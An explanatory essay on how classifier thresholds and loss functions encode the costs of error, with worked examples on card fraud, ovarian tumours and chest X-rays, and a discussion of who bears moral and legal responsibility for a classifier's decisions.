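# Whether a classifier acts on its deployer's utilities, and who is responsible for its decisions

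## Classifiers, utilities and responsibility: the terms of the question

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of several classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a scan as diseased or healthy, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. People act on these labels, as when a hospital treats a patient whose scan was labelled diseased or a lender rejects an applicant labelled unlikely to repay. Most classifiers now learn their rule from past cases, so nobody wrote the rule. The people who built the program, those who bought it and those who act on its output often work for different organisations.

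*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses card payments to show that a bank can rationally refuse a payment that is most likely legitimate. In the paper's illustrative figures, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 per cent on a legitimate one. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank 20 dollars in annoyance, and stopping a fraud is worth 20 dollars to it. If a classifier puts the chance of fraud on a 2,000 dollar payment at 10 per cent, approving the payment would cost the bank 164 dollars on average, and refusing it 16. An honest customer's own loss from a refusal, such as a missed flight, counts only to the extent that it is part of the 20 dollars of annoyance.

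We need to define some terms before we can argue about whose preferences the label "fraud" served here and who answers to the customer for it.

### From labelled examples to a decision

To train a classifier, a developer collects examples and labels each one with its class. An introductory case from Wolfram uses vehicle weights labeled "car" or "truck". The trained classifier labels a 1.6-ton vehicle a car and a 4.2-ton vehicle a truck. A 2.7-ton vehicle is ambiguous, so a score is more useful than a label. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that people often read as the probability of a class.

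A training algorithm adjusts numbers in the program step by step to reduce a loss function, a formula that penalizes errors. One common choice is the squared error. If 1 stands for "truck", a truck with a score of 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the penalty, and a truck with a score of 0.1 adds 0.81. Another is log loss, the negative logarithm of the score for the true class, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It adds 0.11 for the first truck and 2.30 for the second. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) says practitioners use both largely because they are differentiable, which means an algorithm can compute which small change in the numbers will lower the penalty. In its standard form, neither formula has a term for how much a mistake harms anyone.

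A threshold turns the score into a label. Cases that score at or above it go into the positive class (fraud, disease, faulty part) and the rest into the negative class. Anyone with access to the scores can move the threshold without retraining the classifier. The default is usually 0.5. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize the number of correct answers, and so use 0.5 implicitly.

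### Expected utility and the best threshold

Where should the threshold lie? Decision theory answers with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected value. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

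A choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. The walker would most like to stay dry without an umbrella, then to carry one, and least like to get wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, though the ranking is the same. Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, and the preferences need not be selfish. A bank could give its customer's missed flight full weight in its own utility function, but whether it does depends on the bank's preferences.

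For a classifier with two classes the theory gives a short formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is positive. Let $c_M$ be the cost of a miss (a positive case that nobody flags) and $c_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the right decision for the same case. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$. So it pays to flag when

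$$p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_{FA}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_M}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an observer who knows the threshold can try to infer that ratio. The threshold is 0.5 if the costs are equal and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For Elkan's bank, the threshold falls as the payment grows. For a 2,000-dollar payment, a miss costs 2,020 dollars (the sum lost plus the 20 dollars forgone) and a false alarm costs 60 dollars, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 3 per cent. For a 50-dollar payment, the costs are 70 and 21 dollars, so it should refuse only above 23 per cent. If the same classifier gives both payments a 10 per cent chance of fraud, the bank should therefore refuse the larger one and approve the smaller one.

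*ADA511 0.4* (Porta Mana and Mæland, 2025), the notes for a course on data science and AI prototyping, gives an example in which the choice of threshold decides between profit and loss. In the chapter *Accept or discard?*, an automatic device inspects electronic components at the end of an assembly line. The manufacturer gains 1 dollar from a component that works for a year, loses 11 dollars on one that fails within the year, and gains nothing from one that is discarded. *Basic decision problems* calculates that keeping a component with a 10 per cent chance of failing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2 dollars on average, so the device should discard it even though it is 90 per cent likely to be sound. A false alarm (discarding a sound component) costs 1 dollar and a miss (keeping one that fails) costs 11, so the device should discard any component whose chance of failing is above 1/12, or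 about 8.3 per cent.

A later chapter, *First connection with machine learning*, compares two rules on 100,000 simulated components whose chances of failing are 5, 20, 80 or 95 per cent. A rule designed to maximise correct answers gets 87.4 per cent right but loses 26,033 units. A rule designed to maximise expected utility gets 72.7 per cent right and gains 10,086 units. The chapter leaves students to explain this result, which they can do with simple arithmetic on four groups of equal size.

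| Chance of failing | Average gain from keeping a part | Rule for most correct answers | Rule for highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.4 | keep | keep |
| 20% | −1.4 | keep | discard |
| 80% | −8.6 | discard | discard |
| 95% | −10.4 | discard | discard |

The two rules differ only on the roughly 25,000 components with a 20 per cent chance of failing, of which about 20,000 are sound and 5,000 faulty. Keeping them all is correct four times in five but loses a net 35,000 units, because the sound components earn 20,000 and the faulty ones lose 55,000. Discarding them all avoids that loss, which is nearly the whole difference between the two totals, even though it is the wrong decision for most of these components. Both rules use the same probabilities, so better prediction explains none of the difference.

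Much of the field nonetheless evaluates classifiers by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (a large machine-learning conference) and FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability). They also restate a proof that ranking classifiers by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by expected loss when false positives and false negatives are weighted equally. In a criminal court, that would give a wrongful imprisonment the same weight as a wrongful release. However, the survey covers how researchers evaluate classifiers, and a deployer who receives a classifier's scores can still choose another threshold.

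The formula works only if the score is calibrated, which means, for example, that one in ten of the cases scored 0.1 is positive. Many scores are not calibrated. The chapter *Decisions* (2025) from the same course notes plots the output of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 corresponded to probabilities of roughly 75 to 90 per cent, and the probability never rose above about 92 per cent, although the scores ran up to 1. A deployer who applied a well-chosen threshold to such raw scores would be acting on different costs from the ones intended.

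### Where human preferences enter

Somebody's preferences enter this process in at least four places, the earliest being the choice of label. The manufacturer's device predicts failure within one year, but a firm more worried about its reputation might have chosen five years. Often nobody can observe the outcome that matters. A court that cares about new crimes has to train its classifier on something like new arrests, and whoever accepts arrests as a substitute has made a judgement that adjusting the threshold later will not undo.

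A developer can also build the costs into the loss function, by making each missed fault count eleven times as much as each false alarm during training. Changing the mix of training examples can have a similar effect. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ makes a learner with a built-in threshold of 0.5 behave as if the threshold were $p^*$. For the inspection device, that means training on one in eleven of the sound parts. Elkan advised against relying on this method because it has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners, and recommended training on the data as they stand and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

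Then there is the threshold, and a dispute about who should set it. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), objects to classifiers that deliver a bare label, because a label mixes a prediction with a decision and "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". Different users have different utility functions, and a label fits only those who happen to share the one behind it. Harrell would have the developer hand over a probability and leave any yes-or-no choice to the clinic, where the people involved know the utilities. (He accepts plain labels for tasks such as reading printed characters, where there is one right answer and little noise.)

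The medical example in *Decisions* supports him. A clinician has three treatments. The mild one takes four years off a patient's life if the disease is present and none if it is absent, the intensive one does the reverse, and the intermediate one takes off one year either way. The mild treatment is best below a 25 per cent chance of disease, the intensive one above 75 per cent, and the intermediate one in between. A classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" cannot sort patients among three treatments, wherever the developer sets the threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the clinician cannot tell from a "yes" whether the intermediate or the intensive treatment is best. If it is 75 per cent, a "yes" means the intensive treatment is best, but after a "no" the clinician still cannot tell whether to use the mild or the intermediate one.

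The last decision is deployment, which covers whether to use the classifier, on whom, and what consequence follows from a positive label. A deployer can use the same fraud score to block a payment or to prompt a phone call to the cardholder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) says that the design of software reflects the intentions of developers, managers and clients, but users still choose what to do with it in a given setting.

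Different people may make these four choices. A vendor may choose the label and the loss function, while a bank's risk department sets the threshold and its board decides on deployment. If the risk department leaves the threshold at 0.5, nobody may have considered whether the costs implied by that value are right. So it is not obvious what "the deployer's utilities" refers to, even before one asks whether a program can act on them.

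### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" is equally loose. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate several senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The most general is causal responsibility, which an actor has for an event if it was a cause of it, even if not the only or main one. Their test is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. Both the classifier and the analyst who set the threshold pass this test for the refused payment. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the analyst's duty to check the scores.

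Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or to pay compensation. A crime usually requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Negligence, the main route to compensation in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm of the relevant kind that the breach caused. Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability, but there are exceptions. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this can happen even when the party held liable made no causal contribution.

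Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems can bear neither moral nor legal responsibility. No legal system treats them as persons, and the argument against moral responsibility is that a program cannot choose to act otherwise. On this assumption, an AI system can have only causal responsibility and tasks to perform.

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an electorate. The agent must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which asks questions and passes a judgement that may have consequences. Someone can be accountable without being morally responsible, for instance under strict liability, where the law requires no fault. A developer may also be to blame for a careless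 choice of label but never have to explain it to anyone.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The agent must have acted freely and been able to affect the outcome, and must have been suitably aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He may lose it if he ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, since most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. Some recent writers doubt that knowledge is a separate condition, but *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Montminy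 2021) rejects their challenge.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the knowledge must be, and the disagreement has practical consequences for classifiers. Some require a belief that exactly the kind of event that occurred could follow, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. The analyst who sets a fraud threshold at 3 per cent knows that the bank will turn away honest customers, but not which ones or how a refusal will affect them. The employee who has to explain the refusal may be unable to reverse it and may not know how the score was produced. The developer controlled the training, perhaps years earlier, but did not know that a bank would use the scores to block payments outright. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets both conditions.

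## A diagnostic test: reading the costs of error from the threshold

Before surgeons remove an ovarian tumour, they want to know whether it is malignant. A statistical model called ADNEX estimates the probability from nine facts, such as the patient's age, the tumour's diameter and the level of a protein in her blood. Somebody still has to choose the threshold probability for operating. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) derive one from the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm under each outcome. They estimate 95 per cent for an undetected cancer, 15 per cent for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 per cent for an operation on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding and treating a cancer therefore lowers the risk of death or severe harm by 80 percentage points, while a needless operation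 raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 per cent.

An observer who knows only the threshold can run this calculation backwards. If $t$ is the threshold and the scores are calibrated, then

$$\frac{c_M}{c_{FA}} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

A clinic that operates from 6 per cent upwards treats a missed cancer as about 16 times as bad as a needless operation. In other words, it would accept up to 16 needless operations to find one more cancer. A threshold of 1 per cent implies a ratio of 99 to 1, which Wynants and colleagues think a risk-averse person might choose. They also report how ADNEX performs at different thresholds:

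| Threshold | Implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cancers flagged | Benign tumours not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 to 1 | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 97% | 70% |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 93% | 80% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 76% | 90% |

At the common default threshold of 50 per cent, the clinic would miss 24 cancers in every 100 instead of 2. That threshold implies that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad. Few doctors would defend that view, but a clinic may use the threshold only because it was the default.

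The observer also has to know what the label leads to. Wynants and colleagues note that operating usually calls for a higher threshold than sending the patient for a scan. If a score of 6 per cent leads only to a scan, the ratio of 16 to 1 compares a missed cancer with a needless scan.

Statisticians call this kind of inference inverse decision theory. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) proposed it in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening* as a way to find bounds on the relative costs in cervical screening. To see why an observer might get only bounds, suppose a doctor's tests sort patients into groups with a 2, 10 or 40 per cent chance of disease, and the doctor treats only the 10 and 40 per cent groups. The threshold then lies between 2 and 10 per cent, so the cost ratio lies between 9 to 1 and 49 to 1.

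Borderline cases narrow the range. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) note that nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so that decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs liberty against public health, while a decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test does. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer needs about twice as many decisions to halve the margin of error, and that the number needed grows as borderline cases become rarer.

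Even an exact ratio wouldn't determine every cost. For ADNEX, costs of 95, 15, 5 and 0 lead to the same decisions as costs of 80, 0, 5 and 0, so the observer can't tell whether the clinic gave any weight to the harm that women suffer even when doctors find their cancer. Training labels contain even less information about costs. As Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, a record of the best decision in each case doesn't show how much worse it is to misread a stop sign than a postbox.

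### What consistent choices can reveal

Two theorems extend this inference from one threshold to all of a person's choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the first in the 1940s. It applies to preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, when those preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the preferences are never circular. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries exactly as the person does. *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) states the result in terms of losses, which is equivalent. The preferences determine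 the function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The observer finds the utility function by looking for points of indifference. Let good health have a utility of 1 and an undetected cancer a utility of 0. Suppose a patient is indifferent between a needless operation and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of good health and a 5 per cent chance of an undetected cancer. The needless operation then has a utility of 0.95. A threshold is also a point of indifference, because operating and waiting are equally good for a patient whose score lies exactly on it.

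The statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1954 by dropping the assumption that the probabilities are known. His conditions are more demanding, but an observer can work out both a probability function and a utility function from preferences that meet them. The observer separates the two by comparing bets with the same prize. A doctor who would rather win 100 dollars if a tumour is malignant than win 100 dollars if it is benign must think malignancy more likely, provided the money is worth as much to the doctor in either case. If the money would be worth less after bad news, the observer could explain every choice equally well by assuming a higher probability of malignancy and lower utilities if the tumour is malignant.

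Both theorems establish that some function fits the chooser's choices, but not how the chooser arrives at them. For example, a paper test strip might change colour when the concentration of some substance passes a fixed level. If that level corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of disease, the strip's results fit a cost ratio of 99 to 1. But the strip contains dye and antibodies, and nothing in it ranks outcomes. We can call such utilities as-if utilities, because they would explain a system's behaviour whether or not anything in the system represents them.

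This applies to people too. If utility is only a measure of preference, an operation has the higher utility because the patient prefers it, not the other way around. Some people do calculate with explicit costs, as Wynants and colleagues did, but evidence that a system does so would have to come from its internal workings or from how it behaves when circumstances change.

Real people also break the conditions. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a 2025 post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that this is no objection to decision theory, which she treats as a benchmark of consistency rather than a description of how people think. But it does limit what we can infer about the costs of error from people's decisions. If a clinician is stricter in the morning than in the afternoon, no single cost ratio may fit the day's decisions. A fixed threshold is consistent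 by construction, so its consistency is not evidence that the program has preferences.

### One set of labels, two cost ratios

Savage's method depends on a wide range of choices, including bets with matching prizes. A classifier only assigns a label to each case, so the observer has much less to work with. The rule for flagging a case from the previous section can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{c_M}{c_{FA}} > 1.$$

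The labels depend only on the product of the odds and the cost ratio. If the odds are three times too high and the cost ratio is a third as large, every label stays the same.

Two hypothetical clinics test the same patients. The first has a calibrated test and considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 10 per cent. The second considers a miss only three times as bad, so its threshold is 25 per cent, but its test overstates the odds of disease threefold.

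| True chance of disease | First clinic's score (threshold 10%) | Second clinic's score (threshold 25%) | Label at both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | negative |
| 8% | 8% | 21% | negative |
| 12% | 12% | 29% | positive |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | positive |

An observer who sees the labels and knows the patients' true chances of being ill would infer a ratio of 9 to 1 for both clinics, though the second clinic's doctors would give theirs as 3 to 1. If the observer could also see the scores and the later diagnoses, the miscalibration would be clear, since only one in ten of the patients who score 25 per cent turns out to be ill. But the second clinic's doctors may have known that their scores ran high and set the threshold at 25 per cent to compensate, in which case they did weigh the errors at 9 to 1. The program would be identical either way, so the observer could only tell the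 two cases apart by knowing what the doctors believed when they chose the threshold.

ADNEX is a real example. In the data that Wynants and colleagues report, a threshold of 31 per cent gives the fewest errors. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the threshold with the fewest errors would be 50 per cent. Their figures imply that roughly six in ten of the patients who scored between 31 and 50 per cent had cancer, so the scores in this range were too low, though chance may account for some of the gap. An observer who took the scores at face value would infer from the 31 per cent threshold that a missed cancer counted about 2.2 times as much as a false alarm, even though the threshold was chosen by counting every error equally.

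Laidlaw and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the observer and the decision-maker both know the true probabilities. They allow for decision-makers who ignore some of the available information, and show that an observer can often recover the costs anyway. Without some such assumption, an observer is unlikely to recover them. According to *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), which infers preferences from how people gather information before deciding, more than one set of preferences almost always fits the behaviour.

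Workload can also mislead the observer. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which the clinical team chooses a threshold partly by what is feasible on the ward. If there are too few nurses to answer the alerts, the team may have to raise the threshold. An observer would then underestimate how much the team cares about missed cases.

### Whether reporting a score avoids the value judgement

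In every case so far, somebody has had to choose a threshold. The maker of a test might hope to avoid this choice by reporting only the score. Philosophers of science argued about a very similar proposal in the 1950s.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the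 question.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist has to judge whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to a child and a veterinarian wants to give it to a monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict can't serve both. Applying the strictest standard to every use would make the verdict wrong for the less risky ones. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each apply their own utilities.

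A classifier's label corresponds to accepting a hypothesis, in Rudner's sense, and its score corresponds to reporting a probability, as Jeffrey proposed. Harrell's case for giving clinics probabilities instead of labels is essentially Jeffrey's. One ADNEX score can serve both a clinic deciding whether to operate and one deciding whether to order a scan.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that to determine that the probability of a hypothesis is $p$ is to accept the hypothesis that it is $p$, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that Rudner's point was among the most serious difficulties for his own view and that these difficulties might be fatal to it, but he denied that they could rescue Rudner's premise.

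Rudner seems to be right about classifiers, though this matters less than it does for labels. Computing a score doesn't require accepting anything, but a developer who releases the program has accepted that its scores are accurate enough. How accurate they need to be depends on how they are used. If the true probability at a score of 50 per cent is 52 per cent, a clinic with its threshold there is acting on nearly the ratio it intended. If the true probability at a score of 1 per cent is 3 per cent, a clinic with its threshold there is acting on a ratio of 32 to 1 instead of the 99 to 1 it intended. The developer can also publish the calibration errors, but has to stop checking at some point, and when they should stop depends on how much an undetected error would matter.

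Several philosophers have extended Rudner's argument to machine learning. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that developers make social value judgements on behalf of the intended users when they decide how heavily to penalise each type of error in training. A bank that values security over risk-taking, for example, needs a different credit model from one with the opposite priorities. Karaca concedes to Jeffrey that measuring how well a model fits its test data is free of social values, and that values come in when someone asks whether the fit is good enough for a given use. However, the credit model in Karaca's main example outputs only "accept" or "reject". A developer who penalised both types of error equally in training and handed over calibrated scores would avoid much of this argument.

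The reply to that developer is that producing a score already involves accepting data, background knowledge and a model, any of which could be wrong. Karaca quotes Daniel Steel making this point, and also notes Parker's objection that a similar argument about climate models exaggerates how much social values affect the estimates. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results. A developer who reports scores as "low", "medium" and "high" must similarly choose where to draw the lines.

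The same reasoning applies to claims about how well classifiers work in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams tried to predict children's life outcomes and mostly did poorly. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict could discourage useful policies. The opposite mistake could lead governments to spend money on algorithms that don't work and harm the people they were meant to help.

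Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values enter algorithms through design choices inside the program, and not only through the data and the final decisions. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that engineers cannot avoid value judgements, but thinks some of Johnson's reasoning overlooks that engineers make many design choices for accuracy and sound inference. He thinks that calling an algorithm value-laden is a claim about its engineers' choices, and doubts that it means anything to speak of the algorithm's own choices.

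Sterkenburg also borrows a distinction between the reason that moves someone to act and the reason that would justify the act, which helps with the threshold that nobody chose. Rudner's argument establishes that justifying a threshold of 0.5 requires a judgement about the costs of error, but not that anyone made that judgement. The person who installed the software may have had no reason beyond convenience, and the hospital may find a justification only after a patient complains.

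### The umbrella rule

In *AI as Mediator*, Williamson (2021) imagines that after too many soakings he resolves to take an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30 per cent chance of rain. Each morning he checks the forecast on his phone and follows the rule. Williamson says that he himself decided whether to take the umbrella, and that he did so when he adopted the rule. If he leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet, it would be absurd to blame the phone.

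By the threshold formula, the rule implies that getting wet is about 2.3 times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, though Williamson doesn't mention this figure. He describes the rule as accepting rain three times out of ten, which overstates the risk. If the forecasts are calibrated, 30 per cent is the highest risk he takes on any day without an umbrella, and on many days the risk is much lower. If forecasts of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent were equally common, it would rain on 15 per cent of the days when he left the umbrella at home. So even someone who sets his own threshold can misjudge the risk he has accepted.

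His answer is convincing for the case he describes, but small changes to the case make it less clear. Suppose the weather service has been overstating the odds of rain threefold and then corrects its forecasts. Before the correction, he took the umbrella whenever the true chance of rain was above 12.5 per cent, as if getting wet were seven times as bad as carrying it for nothing. Afterwards, he takes it only above 30 per cent. The cost ratio implied by his behaviour has changed, although he made no new decision.

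Or suppose the app shows a picture of an umbrella instead of a percentage. Its designers then choose the threshold for showing it without knowing how much each user dislikes rain, much like Jeffrey's scientist, who has one verdict for both the child and the monkey. Williamson decides only whether to follow the picture. Which of these steps counts as the decision can matter a lot in law.

Williamson concludes that responsibility ultimately lies with whoever commissions the technology. The umbrella example is too weak to support this conclusion, because one man makes the rule, follows it and gets wet, and he can always look out of the window and overrule it. Hospitals divide these roles. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme in which the developers show the clinical team how many alerts each threshold would produce, what share of the alerts would be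 correct and what share of cases they would catch. The team picks a threshold before the classifier goes into use. When a patient later scores just below it, the ward gets no alert, and perhaps nobody there makes any decision about her that day.

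## A chest X-ray classifier trained on its user's costs

The hospital team at the end of the last section applied its preferences after training, by choosing a threshold. A developer can instead build them into the loss function. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports two applications in which training a classifier on its user's costs did not give the best results as measured by those costs. The paper uses the term "aligned learning premise" for the intuitive expectation that it would.

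Autor and colleagues, who are economists, use as their main example a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm inconveniences the patient, while a missed case may be fatal, so a hospital might consider a miss 99 times as bad. A developer could make each pneumonia image count 99 times as much as any other image during training, or train as if all errors were equally bad and then adjust the scores with a short formula. Autor and colleagues found that adjusting the scores afterwards worked better. It even gave a lower weighted loss, which weighted training is supposed to minimise.

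### External and internal alignment

The paper models an engineer who builds a system to give advice about X-rays. The engineer's utility function $u(a, y)$ gives the value of advice $a$ when the patient's true condition is $y$. The system consists of a trained model, which gives a probability for each condition, and a decision rule, such as a threshold. The engineer chooses the loss function for training the model, and the question is whether that choice should depend on $u$.

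External alignment means that the loss function produces a model which, together with the best decision rule, maximises the engineer's expected utility. Internal alignment means that the model minimises the loss function the engineer gave it. Nobody can check either directly, because nobody knows the best model that training could have produced. Autor and colleagues therefore look for another model that does better. If a model trained without the costs achieves a lower weighted loss after they adjust its scores, the model trained with the costs is internally misaligned. If the model trained without the costs also leads to decisions with higher utility, the model trained with them is externally misaligned too. Failing to find a better model doesn't establish alignment, since an untried model might do better.

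### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues treat the loss function as an incentive, much as an economist would treat a bonus scheme. The classifier needn't want anything for this to apply. Training only reduces the loss, so if telling two kinds of image apart barely lowers it, that distinction has little effect on what the network learns to detect.

On this view, the loss function determines which score the network should assign an image, given what it can detect there, which the paper calls choosing. It also determines which differences between images the network comes to detect, which the paper calls learning. Weighting the loss makes the choosing correct but can weaken the incentive for learning.

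To see this with two classes, let $q$ be the probability of pneumonia given everything the network detects in an image, and let $w$ be the weight on pneumonia relative to other images. The expected weighted log loss of a score $p$ is $-wq\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best score:

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w = 1$, the best score is $q$ itself. With $w = 99$, it is much higher:

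| Probability of pneumonia | Best score, ordinary training | Best score, 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The weighted score passes 0.5 when the probability passes 1 per cent, which is the correct threshold for costs of 99 to 1. So a hospital that flags every score above 0.5 makes the decisions it wants, given what the network has learned. (With more than two classes, the best score for each class is its expected utility divided by the sum of the expected utilities of all the classes.)

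But the scores are bunched together near 1. At a probability of 10 per cent, the score is already 0.92, and further evidence can hardly change it. Suppose a network gives every patient in a group a probability of 50 per cent, but could learn to separate them into equal halves with probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent. With ordinary log loss, learning this lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which average one and have a ratio of 99 to 1, it lowers the loss from 0.056 to 0.039, a reduction about a twentieth as large. Autor and colleagues argue that multiplying both weights by the same number wouldn't help, because developers would compensate by using smaller training steps.

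### The experiments

The X-ray experiments used a public collection of chest images with computer-generated labels. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. They trained a 121-layer network on 70 per cent of these, following CheXNeXt, an influential system for detecting chest diseases. In separate experiments, they gave 99 times the usual weight to pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and infiltration (an abnormal density in the lung). Another experiment weighted every class in inverse proportion to its frequency, a common way to handle rare classes.

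They also used a different type of network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They gave the 99-fold weight to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

For each experiment, the researchers trained five networks with the weights and five without, and adjusted the scores of the unweighted networks with the formula above. They scaled the weights so that a network that predicted from class frequencies alone would start with the same loss under both methods. The table shows the best result each run reached on the test images, averaged over the five runs. Lower loss and higher utility are better. Utility here counts correct answers, with a correct answer on the emphasised class worth 99 times as much as any other. Its scale differs between rows.

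| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: costs in training | Weighted loss: costs applied afterwards | Utility: costs in training | Utility: costs applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
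| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven experiments. For pneumonia the average loss was 7 per cent lower, and the worst of the five adjusted networks had a lower loss (0.755) than the best of the five weighted ones (0.796). The two ranges overlapped only for infiltration.

The evidence on utility, which is what a hospital would care about, is weaker. Utility rose by 5.8 per cent for pneumonia but was unchanged to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. For cats it rose by only 0.1 per cent, though the loss fell by 27 per cent. Autor and colleagues expected smaller differences in utility, because a better score changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold. The pneumonia figure also depends on few patients, since only about 0.3 per cent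 of the images were labelled pneumonia. That implies 50 or 60 cases in the test set, and training more networks doesn't add more.

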